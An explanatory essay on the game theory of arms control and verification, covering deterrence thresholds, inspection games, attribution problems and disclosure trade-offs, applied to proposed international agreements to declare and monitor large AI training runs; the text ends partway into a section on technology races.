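# Restricting dangerous technology: how verifiable records change the incentives to cooperate or cheat

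## Why rivals race when all would prefer restraint

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit weapons that each could build alone. States have made such agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and similar ones on pollutants, and researchers now propose them for the most capable AI systems. Under any of these agreements, a state that keeps to a limit while its rival secretly breaks it may end up worse off than if there had been no agreement. This risk explains the interest in verifiable records, which are records of what each party did that even a distrustful outsider can check. Such records sometimes make restraint safe and sometimes have no effect on the race, depending largely on what the rivals wanted in the first place.

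Restraint here means keeping to a limit on a technology, whether or not a treaty requires it. Cheating means secretly breaking an agreed limit, and racing means developing the technology openly when no agreement is in force.

### Two games

Two simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describe the problem. In both, two states each decide whether to hold back or go ahead, and four letters stand for a state's possible payoffs. T is its payoff for going ahead while the other holds back, which is cheating if they have an agreement. C is its payoff when both hold back, R when both race, and S when it holds back alone. Higher numbers are better, and the units are arbitrary.

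| This state | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead | Holds back | T = 5 | T = 3 |
| Holds back | Holds back | C = 3 | C = 5 |
| Goes ahead | Goes ahead | R = 1 | R = 1 |
| Holds back | Goes ahead | S = 0 | S = 0 |

In this example of a prisoner's dilemma, two rival states each choose whether to go ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. If the rival holds back, a state gets 5 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If the rival goes ahead, it gets 1 by going ahead and 0 by holding back. Going ahead is better either way, so both states do it and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work. The argument doesn't depend on distrust either, since a state gains 2 by going ahead if it is certain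 its rival will hold back, but only 1 if it is certain its rival will go ahead.

The assurance game swaps two of the payoffs, so that mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to international politics. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so a hunter leaves only because he fears that someone else will.

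If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back brings it 5p on average and going ahead brings 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one third. If S, the payoff from holding back alone, is −2 instead of 0, p must be above three fifths. States that both want restraint can therefore still race, and they are more likely to do so the worse it is to hold back alone.

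Military planners have reasoned in similar terms. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson expected a defensive advantage if Britain built alone, a serious loss if Russia built alone, and an expensive standoff if both did. He favoured building, but did not list the case in which neither side built.

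### What it helps to know

Suppose each state can reliably see what the other has done before committing itself. In the assurance game, this more or less solves the problem. A state that sees its rival holding back gets 5 by doing the same and 3 by going ahead, so it holds back. The rival can foresee this, so it can safely hold back first, and neither state has to threaten the other.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, knowing what a rival is doing doesn't remove the incentive to race. A state that sees its rival holding back still gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer whose corn ripens second will not help today, because he knows that his neighbour would have no reason to help tomorrow, once his own harvest is in. Both lose their harvests, though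 each can see what the other does.

The prisoner's dilemma changes when the others respond to cheating they detect, for example by imposing sanctions or resuming their own programmes. Suppose the response reliably lowers the cheat's payoff by 3. That payoff, T, then falls from 5 to 2, below the 3 for mutual restraint, which puts the payoffs in the same order as in the assurance game. Without the record, nobody would know when to respond. One common source of such a response is repeated play, in which a state can respond to cheating in the next round.

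Jervis similarly thought inspection helps when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. He added that even perfect inspection cannot stop a state from turning aggressive later, though it can give warning. Warning is most useful to a state that can safely wait for it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions before responding. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger by then. So a record can fail to secure restraint even between states that both want it, if one betrayal would ruin either of them.

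### The security dilemma and arms control

Restraint would be easier if states could infer each other's intentions from their weapons, but mostly they cannot. Jervis defined the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany began to build a fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The Germans, however, knew that their colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

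Both sides could already count ships, so an accurate count would not have ended that quarrel. Fearing the worst is also sometimes right. Jervis describes the opposite error, in which British leaders in the 1930s mistook Hitler for a statesman with limited grievances.

Arms control theory grew out of the idea that enemies can still share military interests. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin put "cooperation even between potential enemies" at the centre of the subject, rejecting the view most people held in the 1950s that disarmament and military policy were separate or opposed. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that their main worry was surprise attack. If whoever strikes first gains an enormous advantage, each side may attack because it expects the other to, even though both prefer peace. Removing that advantage serves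 both sides, and they need not become friends or even reduce their weapons to do so. *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper from the same period, warned that by some measures arms control might not reduce the level of armament at all.

Cooperation requires a shared interest in some outcome. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argued that the technical problem of proving compliance is secondary to whether the parties want a deal. He thought the great powers at the time did not want one, largely because their leaders saw little harm in failing to agree. During the Cold War, leaders did not see that harm vividly until the Cuban Missile Crisis.

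### Which game AI rivals are in

Economists and philosophers who model the AI race disagree on this point because they differ on whether the payoffs should include a disaster that would strike both countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a country that pauses alone always loses ground, and every country cuts safety to the minimum. The formula leaves out a shared disaster because the paper treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a future one. A government that weighed the two dangers differently would have different payoffs and might not face a prisoner's dilemma.

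*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field). Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms everybody. If the states think that harm would be small compared with the value of winning safely, racing is the only stable outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma is one version of this case. If they think the harm would be greater, they may be in an assurance game, and if they think it would be greater still, both pause whatever the other does. When the rivals are unequal, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard prefers to race.

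Each government's choice depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is, and two governments may well believe different things. If only one is determined to race, that is enough to prevent mutual restraint. When racing is one state's best choice whatever the other does, the other has to expect a race and so races too, even if it would gladly have matched its rival's restraint.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argued that the two games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and called for better models of how agreements hold where no higher authority can enforce them. The criticism is fair up to a point, because a table of four outcomes leaves out delay, partial compliance and doubtful evidence, which are most of what a real inspector deals with. The games are still useful for finding out whether a dispute is about evidence or about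 aims.

### A running example: declaring large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a simple agreement that can serve as a running example. In it, the United States and China agree to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation, and to let each other monitor these runs. (Training is the long calculation that produces an AI model from data.) A state cheats by keeping a large run secret. The agreement gives each side warning of what the other is building, but does not limit what either may build. Daley assumes that both states want this warning, and acknowledges that verification cannot make them want it. A state that expects a small lead to give it a lasting monopoly would have no reason to sign.

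The threshold counts compute, the chips and chip-hours used to train and run AI systems. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Compute is the usual measure because it is physical. Anyone can copy an algorithm without leaving much trace, but a large training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that make control feasible: outsiders can detect large installations, the quantity is measurable, a supplier can deny chips to a buyer, and the supply chain is narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chips require, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory.

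Lawmakers already use compute in this way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California set its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

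Compute becomes a worse measure of capability as methods improve. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) put the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability at between threefold and sixtyfold. Developers would then need only a tenth of the original compute after about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more each year. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason longer or try many answers. Ansari suggests in *Beyond Training* (2026) that a capability which takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. Daley therefore defends training compute as a near-term warning sign and expects that the parties will have to change what they monitor.

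### What a record has to establish

A verifiable record of a declared run must show who carried it out, how many operations it used, which chips it ran on, when it took place, and that nobody has altered the record since. It must prove this even to a reader who assumes that the other side is lying. Digital signatures from the chips can supply part of the proof.

Even then, the records may be incomplete. A state could file accurate records of ten runs and hide an eleventh. Showing that a set of records is complete is harder than showing that any single record is true, because it requires knowing about every place where a run could have happened. Koopmanschap and Barten illustrate the problem with figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, somewhere between hundreds of thousands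 and several million have no known owner. Inspectors with legal powers should do better than Epoch, which worked from outside and was not trying to police a treaty, but they would have to do much better to rule out a hidden cluster.

A record can also reveal more than anyone meant to share. Compliance information shows whether a state kept the agreement, which in the running example means declaring every large run. Capability information shows how strong a state is, such as how fast it can bring chips into use or where its bottlenecks lie. A record can also expose unrelated secrets, such as a company's training methods or a military project in the same building. An inspector who checks a data centre's logs to verify one declaration may learn all of this, which is one reason rivals may refuse to be monitored.

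Several separate steps lie between a record and any effect on behaviour. Suppose that electricity data show a cluster of chips running at full load for two months with no declaration on file. Collecting those data is monitoring. Verification is judging whether the load came from one forbidden run or thousands of small permitted jobs. Attribution is establishing who was responsible, which might be a government, a company hiding from its own government, or a foreign customer who rented the machines. A developer can deliberately make this harder by spreading a run across several firms or countries.

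Response is the last step, and it can come too late. If the inspectors identify the training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it elsewhere, they have, in Daley's terms, information but no warning. He proposes monitoring while training is still under way. He also proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on the consequences, starting with closer inspection or suspended market access.

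## Game theory of detection: when the risk of being caught makes restraint pay

A state that expects to deal with the same rival for years has something to lose by cheating, because the rival can respond by racing. Whether that threat deters cheating depends on how likely the rival is to notice, how soon it would notice, and how much the state cares about later consequences.

### How likely detection has to be

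Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier table repeatedly, with no fixed end. Each gets C = 3 per period while both hold back, and T = 5 in a period when it cheats alone. If either detects cheating, both race from the next period onwards and each gets R = 1 per period.

The number d, between 0 and 1, is the weight a state puts on the next period. A payoff one period away counts for d times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two periods away for d² times as much, and so on. It can also stand for the chance that the relationship lasts another period. Experimenters reproduce that chance in the laboratory by ending each game at random, with a probability the players know (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*).

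Cheating for one period gains T − C = 2. With probability q the rival notices, and the cheat then loses C − R = 2 in every later period. After discounting, those losses add up to d/(1 − d) times 2. Restraint therefore pays when

q × (C − R) × d/(1 − d) ≥ T − C,

which rearranges to

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − C) / (d(C − R)).

The same condition applies to a state that plans to keep cheating until its rival notices, because after each period of undetected cheating it faces the same choice again.

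With d = 0.9, the rival needs to detect cheating only about 11% of the time. With d = 0.5 it has to detect cheating every time, and below that no record is good enough to deter it. Imperfect monitoring can therefore support an agreement between patient states, which is the main theoretical reason for not insisting on certainty. However, the required detection rate rises sharply with T, the payoff from cheating. If T were 21 instead of 5, a state with d = 0.9 would cheat unless detection were certain.

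The formula assumes that a betrayed state cannot infer cheating from the fall in its own payoff from 3 to 0. In most real situations, a loss that large would reveal the cheating. The formula therefore suits cases where the harm arrives later or could have several causes, such as a secret training run whose product nobody has used yet.

### How soon it has to come

If detection is certain but slow, the cheat collects T for k periods and R ever after, a weighted average of T(1 − dᵏ) + Rdᵏ per period. Restraint pays if this is no more than C, so dᵏ must be at least (T − C)/(T − R), which is one half with these payoffs. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, restraint between states with d = 0.9 pays if the delay is six periods but not if it is seven. With d = 0.99, restraint pays for delays of up to 68 periods.

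Random detection deters cheating better than a fixed delay of the same average length. If the chance of detection is one in nine each period, the average wait is nine periods, yet this is just enough to deter a state with d = 0.9. A fixed delay of seven periods is too long to deter the same state. Random detection works better because early discovery hurts the cheat most, and there is always some risk of it.

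This assumes that racing still reduces the cheat's payoff to R after k periods. If the cheat has by then built a lead that no rival can close, detection comes too late to achieve anything. This danger grows as AI development speeds up.

### False alarms

Monitoring systems also produce false alarms. Suppose both states can see an alarm that goes off in half the periods when one of them cheats and in 5% of the periods when neither does. If every alarm leads to permanent racing, the agreement has slightly more than a 50% chance of collapsing within 14 periods even if nobody cheats. With d = 0.9, each state's average payoff is 2.38 instead of 3.

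A more forgiving rule, under which the states race for four periods after an alarm and then return to restraint, raises the average to 2.73 and still deters cheating. Three periods would be too few. The best punishment in this example is therefore the shortest one that deters cheating, because innocent parties will suffer it.

Green and Porter worked out this logic for business cartels in 1984. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009), which tests related predictions in the laboratory, explains their model. The firms in a cartel agree to limit output, but each sees only the market price. A low price may mean that a partner has sold too much or that demand has dropped. The firms keep output low while the price stays above a threshold. When it falls below the threshold, they compete normally for a fixed number of periods. Since each firm finds it worthwhile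 to comply, every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms can work this out but must still compete, because excusing low prices would make cheating profitable.

Better evidence reduces the waste. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) showed how the players' gains from cooperating depend on the accuracy of evidence that arrives at random moments, and Kandori (1992) proved that more accurate public monitoring widens the range of results that players can sustain. In the alarm example, suppose the states add a second, independent test with the same error rates and respond only when both tests indicate a breach. They catch cheating only a quarter of the time, but false alarms fall to one period in 400. Deterring cheating now takes six periods of racing instead of four, but the average payoff still rises to 2.98, close to the full 3.

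Firms in a cartel all see the same price, so they all know when a price war has started and when it should end. Rival states with separate intelligence services often lack that common knowledge. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish misperception, which is imperfect observation of what an adversary did, from misunderstanding, which includes uncertainty about what the adversary has observed. Suppose an analyst wrongly reports a hidden data centre in a rival country, and the analyst's government resumes its own programme. The rival government, which kept the agreement, sees an unprovoked breach and retaliates.

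Acemoglu and Wolitzky study such errors in a repeated assurance game in which each side fears the other may be bent on conflict. The two sides can still cooperate eventually if both can see the errors, but private errors can trap them in conflict permanently, and this can be fairly likely even when errors are very rare. A record that both parties can consult therefore has value beyond its accuracy, because each knows what the other has seen.

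### The inspector's own incentives

Monitoring has been automatic so far, but in practice someone has to decide whether to inspect, and inspections cost money and use up goodwill. In the table below, the inspector loses 1 by inspecting and 10 by missing a violation. An inspection always finds a violation if there is one. A state gains 2 if it cheats undetected and loses 2 if it is caught.

| | State complies | State cheats |
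|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −1, state 0 | Inspector −1, state −2 |
| Inspector stays home | Inspector 0, state 0 | Inspector −10, state 2 |

Neither side can settle on one course of action. If the state always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting, the state would then start to cheat, and inspections would resume. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by leaving, both sides choose at random. The inspector inspects half the time, so the state gains an average of 0 whether it cheats or complies. The state cheats 10% of the time, so the inspector loses an average of 1 whether it inspects or not.

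If the penalty for getting caught rises from 2 to 8, the state still cheats 10% of the time, because that rate depends only on the inspector's costs. The inspector now inspects 20% of the time instead of 50%, since 20% is enough to make cheating worth 0. Halving the cost of an inspection would cut cheating to 5%.

The model assumes that the inspector cannot commit to a plan. A 1989 model by Tsebelis makes the same assumption about police and criminals. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), the police in that model randomise between working and shirking, while the criminals randomise between crime and obeying the law.

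An inspector does much better if it can announce a strategy in advance and be bound by it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. Suppose that, with the original penalty, the inspector commits to inspecting at random 51% of the time. Cheating then gives the state an average payoff slightly below 0, so it always complies. The inspection rate hardly changes, but cheating falls from 10% to zero and the inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.51. The heavier penalty also becomes useful, because with a penalty of 8 the inspector could get the same compliance by committing to inspect 21% of the time, for an average loss of 0.21.

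Commitment is also an advantage in longer games. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, analysed an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over time. The best random schedule is the same with or without commitment, but with commitment the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reached a similar conclusion for inspections that can raise false alarms, under assumptions they considered reasonable.

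An inspector that has committed to inspections must keep paying for them even though it expects to find the state innocent. Inspections that never find anything give a finance ministry a reason to cut their funding. A treaty can help by fixing the number of inspections and choosing the sites by lot.

### Does better detection always reduce cheating?

In the simple inspection game, better detection reduces both cheating and inspection. If inspections caught only 60% of violations, the inspector would inspect 83% of the time and the state would cheat 17% of the time. With perfect inspections, those figures would fall to 50% and 10%. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived the result that an inspector uses better technology less often as one of several "paradoxes of information". This result does not by itself imply more cheating.

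More cheating is possible when the evidence is ambiguous. O'Neill (1991) wrote *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* in response to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification systems to leave as little doubt as possible about Soviet compliance. In O'Neill's model, an observer sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to accuse. The quality of a test depends on both how often it leads to an accusation when there has been a violation and how often it does so when there hasn't. US intelligence agencies in the 1970s rated verification by the first number alone, describing a 90% chance of detection as "high confidence". O'Neill pointed out that an observer who always made an accusation would get a perfect score by that standard.

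In one of O'Neill's examples, the observer replaces a poor test with a better one. The new test indicates guilt in 76% of violations instead of 30%, and in 10% of innocent cases instead of 20%. Cheating drops from 53% to 12%. But when the new test indicates guilt, the observer puts the chance of a violation at only 50%, instead of 63% with the old test, because cheating is now so rare that a false alarm is about as likely. A government that chose the test that left it most confident of guilt after a positive result would therefore choose the worse one.

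In another example, a better test raises cheating from 12.5% to 14.3%. The test is especially reliable when it indicates guilt, so the observer becomes more cautious about accusing. The chance of a false accusation falls by 13.5 percentage points, and the chance of catching a real violation falls by about half a point. The other side foresees this caution and cheats a little more. Even so, both sides prefer the new test.

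### Who did it

Proof of a breach does not always identify the culprit, and a response aimed at the wrong party could wreck the agreement.

Baliga and colleagues studied this problem with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender. One of them may get an opportunity to attack, and the defender's evidence may be missing or misleading. The defender wants to retaliate, but only against the guilty party, so it acts only when it is confident enough about who attacked.

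The defender can make three kinds of mistake: missing an attack, seeing one where there was none, or blaming the wrong party. Iran missed the Stuxnet worm's attack on its centrifuges, blaming the damage on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 1998 the United States traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq, and sent a strike team, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

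Attackers in this model affect each other even though they never communicate. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less, so the others attack more as well. Baliga and colleagues concluded that a defender cannot deter its adversaries one at a time.

In the model, some improvements in evidence always strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms helps because the defender can take each remaining alarm more seriously. Detecting attacks that the defender used to miss also helps, provided that it correctly identifies who carried them out, or that the better detection doesn't affect how well it tells attackers apart. More surprisingly, the defender gains if it stops detecting attacks that it could never have attributed to the real culprit confidently enough to retaliate. Detecting those attacks never led to punishment of the guilty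 party, but it made it harder to be sure of anyone else's guilt.

Other improvements can backfire. In one example, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is always right. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then improves its sensors so that it detects every Israeli attack, but it mistakes the ones it used to miss for Saudi attacks. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is now too unreliable for Iran to act on, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Because some of those attacks look Israeli, evidence against Israel also becomes less reliable, and Iran stops acting on that too. Both countries end up attacking at every opportunity, and Iran never retaliates. A sensor that found more undeclared training runs but often attributed them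 to the wrong developer could do similar damage.

More certainty can also weaken deterrence when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States sees evidence pointing to North Korean servers in three quarters of North Korean attacks, and in a quarter of cases without an attack. It is willing to retaliate if North Korea is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the United States retaliates two thirds of the times it sees such evidence.

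American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find it, but they find it too rarely for this alone to deter an attack. When they see the servers without the snippet, they have more reason than before to suspect a false alarm, so the United States retaliates after only a third of those alarms. North Korea's attack rate rises from a quarter to a third. If attacks do enough damage, the United States is worse off than before, even though it has strictly better information.

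A defender that can commit to a retaliation policy also faces fewer attacks from everyone, but the best policy does not always involve more retaliation. In one example, a defender without commitment retaliates half the time after both weak and strong evidence. With commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. Because the policy deters some attacks, a larger share of the weak evidence comes from false alarms.

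In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use the milder weapon in doubtful cases where it would otherwise have used the harsher one. This complicates Daley's proposal to respond to a suspected breach with measures such as closer inspection or suspended market access. Such measures make sense if the defender would otherwise do nothing in a doubtful case, but are less attractive if they replace a harsher response that the cheat would have feared.

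Attackers can also plant evidence. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In the model, attackers are most tempted to imitate parties that have a reputation for aggression or whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because the defender readily believes evidence against them. A state whose conduct is easy to trace may therefore need protection against forgery, such as signatures that outsiders cannot copy.

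### What the models assume

Monitoring can deter cheating only if the potential cheat knows roughly how good it is. A secret improvement may help a government catch a violation, but it cannot discourage one that the other side believes is safe. Meeting the thresholds for q and k makes lasting restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that sufficiently patient players can sustain either cooperation or defection, so two states that satisfy every condition may still race because each expects the other to.

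A bigger assumption is that somebody will respond to a detected breach. Let r be the chance that they do. The condition for restraint then applies to q times r, which has to reach 0.11 when d = 0.9. A record that exposes every breach is not enough if the chance of a response is one in ten, whereas exposing one breach in eight is enough if a response is certain. Baliga and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the defender always gains from punishing a guilty attacker. Real governments may have reasons not to respond, since sanctions hurt the country that imposes them and a public accusation may end an agreement it still values.

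The threat of permanent racing may not be believed, because once a breach is discovered, both states would be better off forgiving it and returning to restraint. A state that expects to be forgiven has little to fear from being caught. Shorter punishments are easier to believe, but they require better detection.

States must also value the future enough to forgo the immediate gain from cheating. A leader who expects to lose office next year may give later periods little weight, whatever the country's long-term interest. A fixed end date is worse still. If both states know that an agreement will lapse after ten periods, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth. Because both expect racing in the tenth period whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so both states cheat from the first.

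## Theory of disclosure: why rivals may refuse to be watched

A state decides how much to let its rivals see, and even a state that is keeping an agreement may turn inspectors away to protect its other secrets. Inspection models usually leave out this choice and assume that the inspector has access.

### A deal that one side has to watch

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states rarely agree on whatever settlement an arms race would eventually produce, when doing so would save the cost of the race. They think the usual explanation, that each state fears secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not arming by letting inspectors go wherever they like. If cheating were the only worry, states would allow such inspections and sign.

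Their model has two states, one that may arm and one that may monitor it. They bargain over some dispute, and each period runs as follows:

1. The monitoring state either takes costly action against its rival or offers a settlement. The action could be war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The arming state opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, then accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability p.
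4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out at once, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength to get better terms. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability t, which is higher when the arming state is open.

With no deal, the arming state invests in weapons and stays closed. It stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that it is not trying to hide its weapons programme, since its rival already expects it to arm.

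Under a deal, the arming state promises not to invest and the monitoring state offers more generous terms in return. If the monitoring state detects cheating, it withdraws those terms, and in the simplest case both states go back to acting as if there were no deal.

### How much monitoring a deal needs

The arming state will keep its promise only if cheating doesn't pay, which requires

d × [p + t(1 − p)] × G ≥ −k + d × p × D.

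As before, d is the weight a state puts on the next period, but k now stands for a cost instead of a delay. G is the deal's surplus, meaning what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. D is how much better off a cheating state would be if it armed successfully than if its rival caught and punished it.

The cheat's expected gain is on the right-hand side, and its expected loss is on the left. The monitoring state can offer at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance, and the cheat loses this reward if its attempt succeeds or if its rival detects a failed attempt. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting minimum for t the transparency requirement.

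Suppose that d = 0.95, k = 0.2, G = 2 and D = 6. If an attempt to arm has a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitoring state needs to detect only about 11% of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 30%, it needs to detect about 71%. Doubling the prize, D, to 12 also raises the required detection rate, from 11% to 44% when the chance of success is 10%. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a hidden bomb changes the balance of power much more when nobody else has one.

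Sometimes a state's own spies and satellites are good enough to meet the requirement. The two sides can then make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Such deals suit warships, which are large and look different from merchant ships, but not equally powerful cyber weapons. If spies and satellites would detect 40% of attempts, that is enough in the first case above but not in the second, where the arming state would have to let its rival see more.

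The model leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman think would make little difference unless they were common.

### How much monitoring a state can stand

Opening up raises t, but it may also show the monitoring state where its rival is weak. An inspector looking for banned weapons at a military base also learns how to attack the base. If the monitoring state learns enough, it will do better by attacking or outbuilding its rival than by keeping the deal. The arming state can foresee this, and it can instead shut the inspectors out and arm openly.

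Coe and Vaynman's security requirement is that a deal be worth at least as much to the two states together as their alternatives to it. The monitoring state could instead exploit its rival's openness, and the arming state could close up and arm. If these two options are worth more in total than the deal, no division of its benefits will keep both states in it.

The transparency requirement therefore sets a minimum for t, and the security requirement sets a maximum. In the example where the minimum is 0.71, if openness becomes unsafe only above 0.85, any level between the two works. If it becomes unsafe above 0.6, no level works, and a compromise at 0.65 would be too low for transparency and too high for security.

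If monitoring reveals nothing of military use, the states face no trade-off and can always make a deal, even with imperfect monitoring. If the trade-off is severe, no level of openness supports a deal, even though both states would gain from one. The results are similar when both states can arm and monitor each other, and a severe trade-off for either state is then enough to prevent a deal.

Coe and Vaynman say the first result holds however tempting cheating is. If monitoring is perfect, a state that breaks the deal faces the same arms race it would have had without one, so the deal puts neither side at a military disadvantage and saves both money while it lasts. However, their proof assumes periods so short that an attempt to arm has only a small chance of success in any one of them. In the example above, with the other values fixed, even certain detection is not enough once p passes about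 0.37. The result is therefore more convincing for something like a fleet, which takes years to build, than for a technology that could advance decisively before anyone reacts.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, and a state could disguise it as conventional explosives testing at many military bases, so inspectors would need access to all of them. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants also has less to lose from inspections than one whose plants belong to an army that keeps the government in power.

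Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman trace failed negotiations in three periods to this trade-off. Some of those negotiations were over Iraq, which obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had little left to hide.

### Which technologies are hardest to limit

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit some of these technologies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why states have limited some and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armies and industry use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is.

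The two properties correspond to Coe and Vaynman's two requirements. When military and civilian versions look alike, a state needs more access to be sure its rival is complying. When the technology is widespread, each visit exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout armies and industry |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Deals that avoid or restrict inspections (warships) |
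| Military use hard to recognise | Deals with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of them more than once because they had changed over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only agreement in any of the five cases was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The pattern fits the theory, but five cases are few, and Vaynman and Volpe did the classifying themselves. They also acknowledge that the balance of power, domestic politics and other factors affect whether states agree.

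They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. Any sign that a system is military would lie deep in its code, and few governments would show a rival that code because the same methods are used throughout their armed forces and economy. They suggest limiting how states use AI instead of what AI they possess, but then other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

Agreements on compute avoid part of this problem, because a rule that covers every training run above a certain size does not require anyone to decide whether a run is military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could in principle have banned all mechanised vehicles to avoid distinguishing military from civilian ones. That would have been very burdensome, whereas declaring large training runs demands little. Integration is still a problem, though. Daley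 points out that the cluster that trains a declared model may also do intelligence and military work.

### When rivals learn how strong they are

Information about a rival can also be dangerous when nobody is planning an attack. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that have no agreement with each other and are racing to develop a powerful and hazardous technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon.

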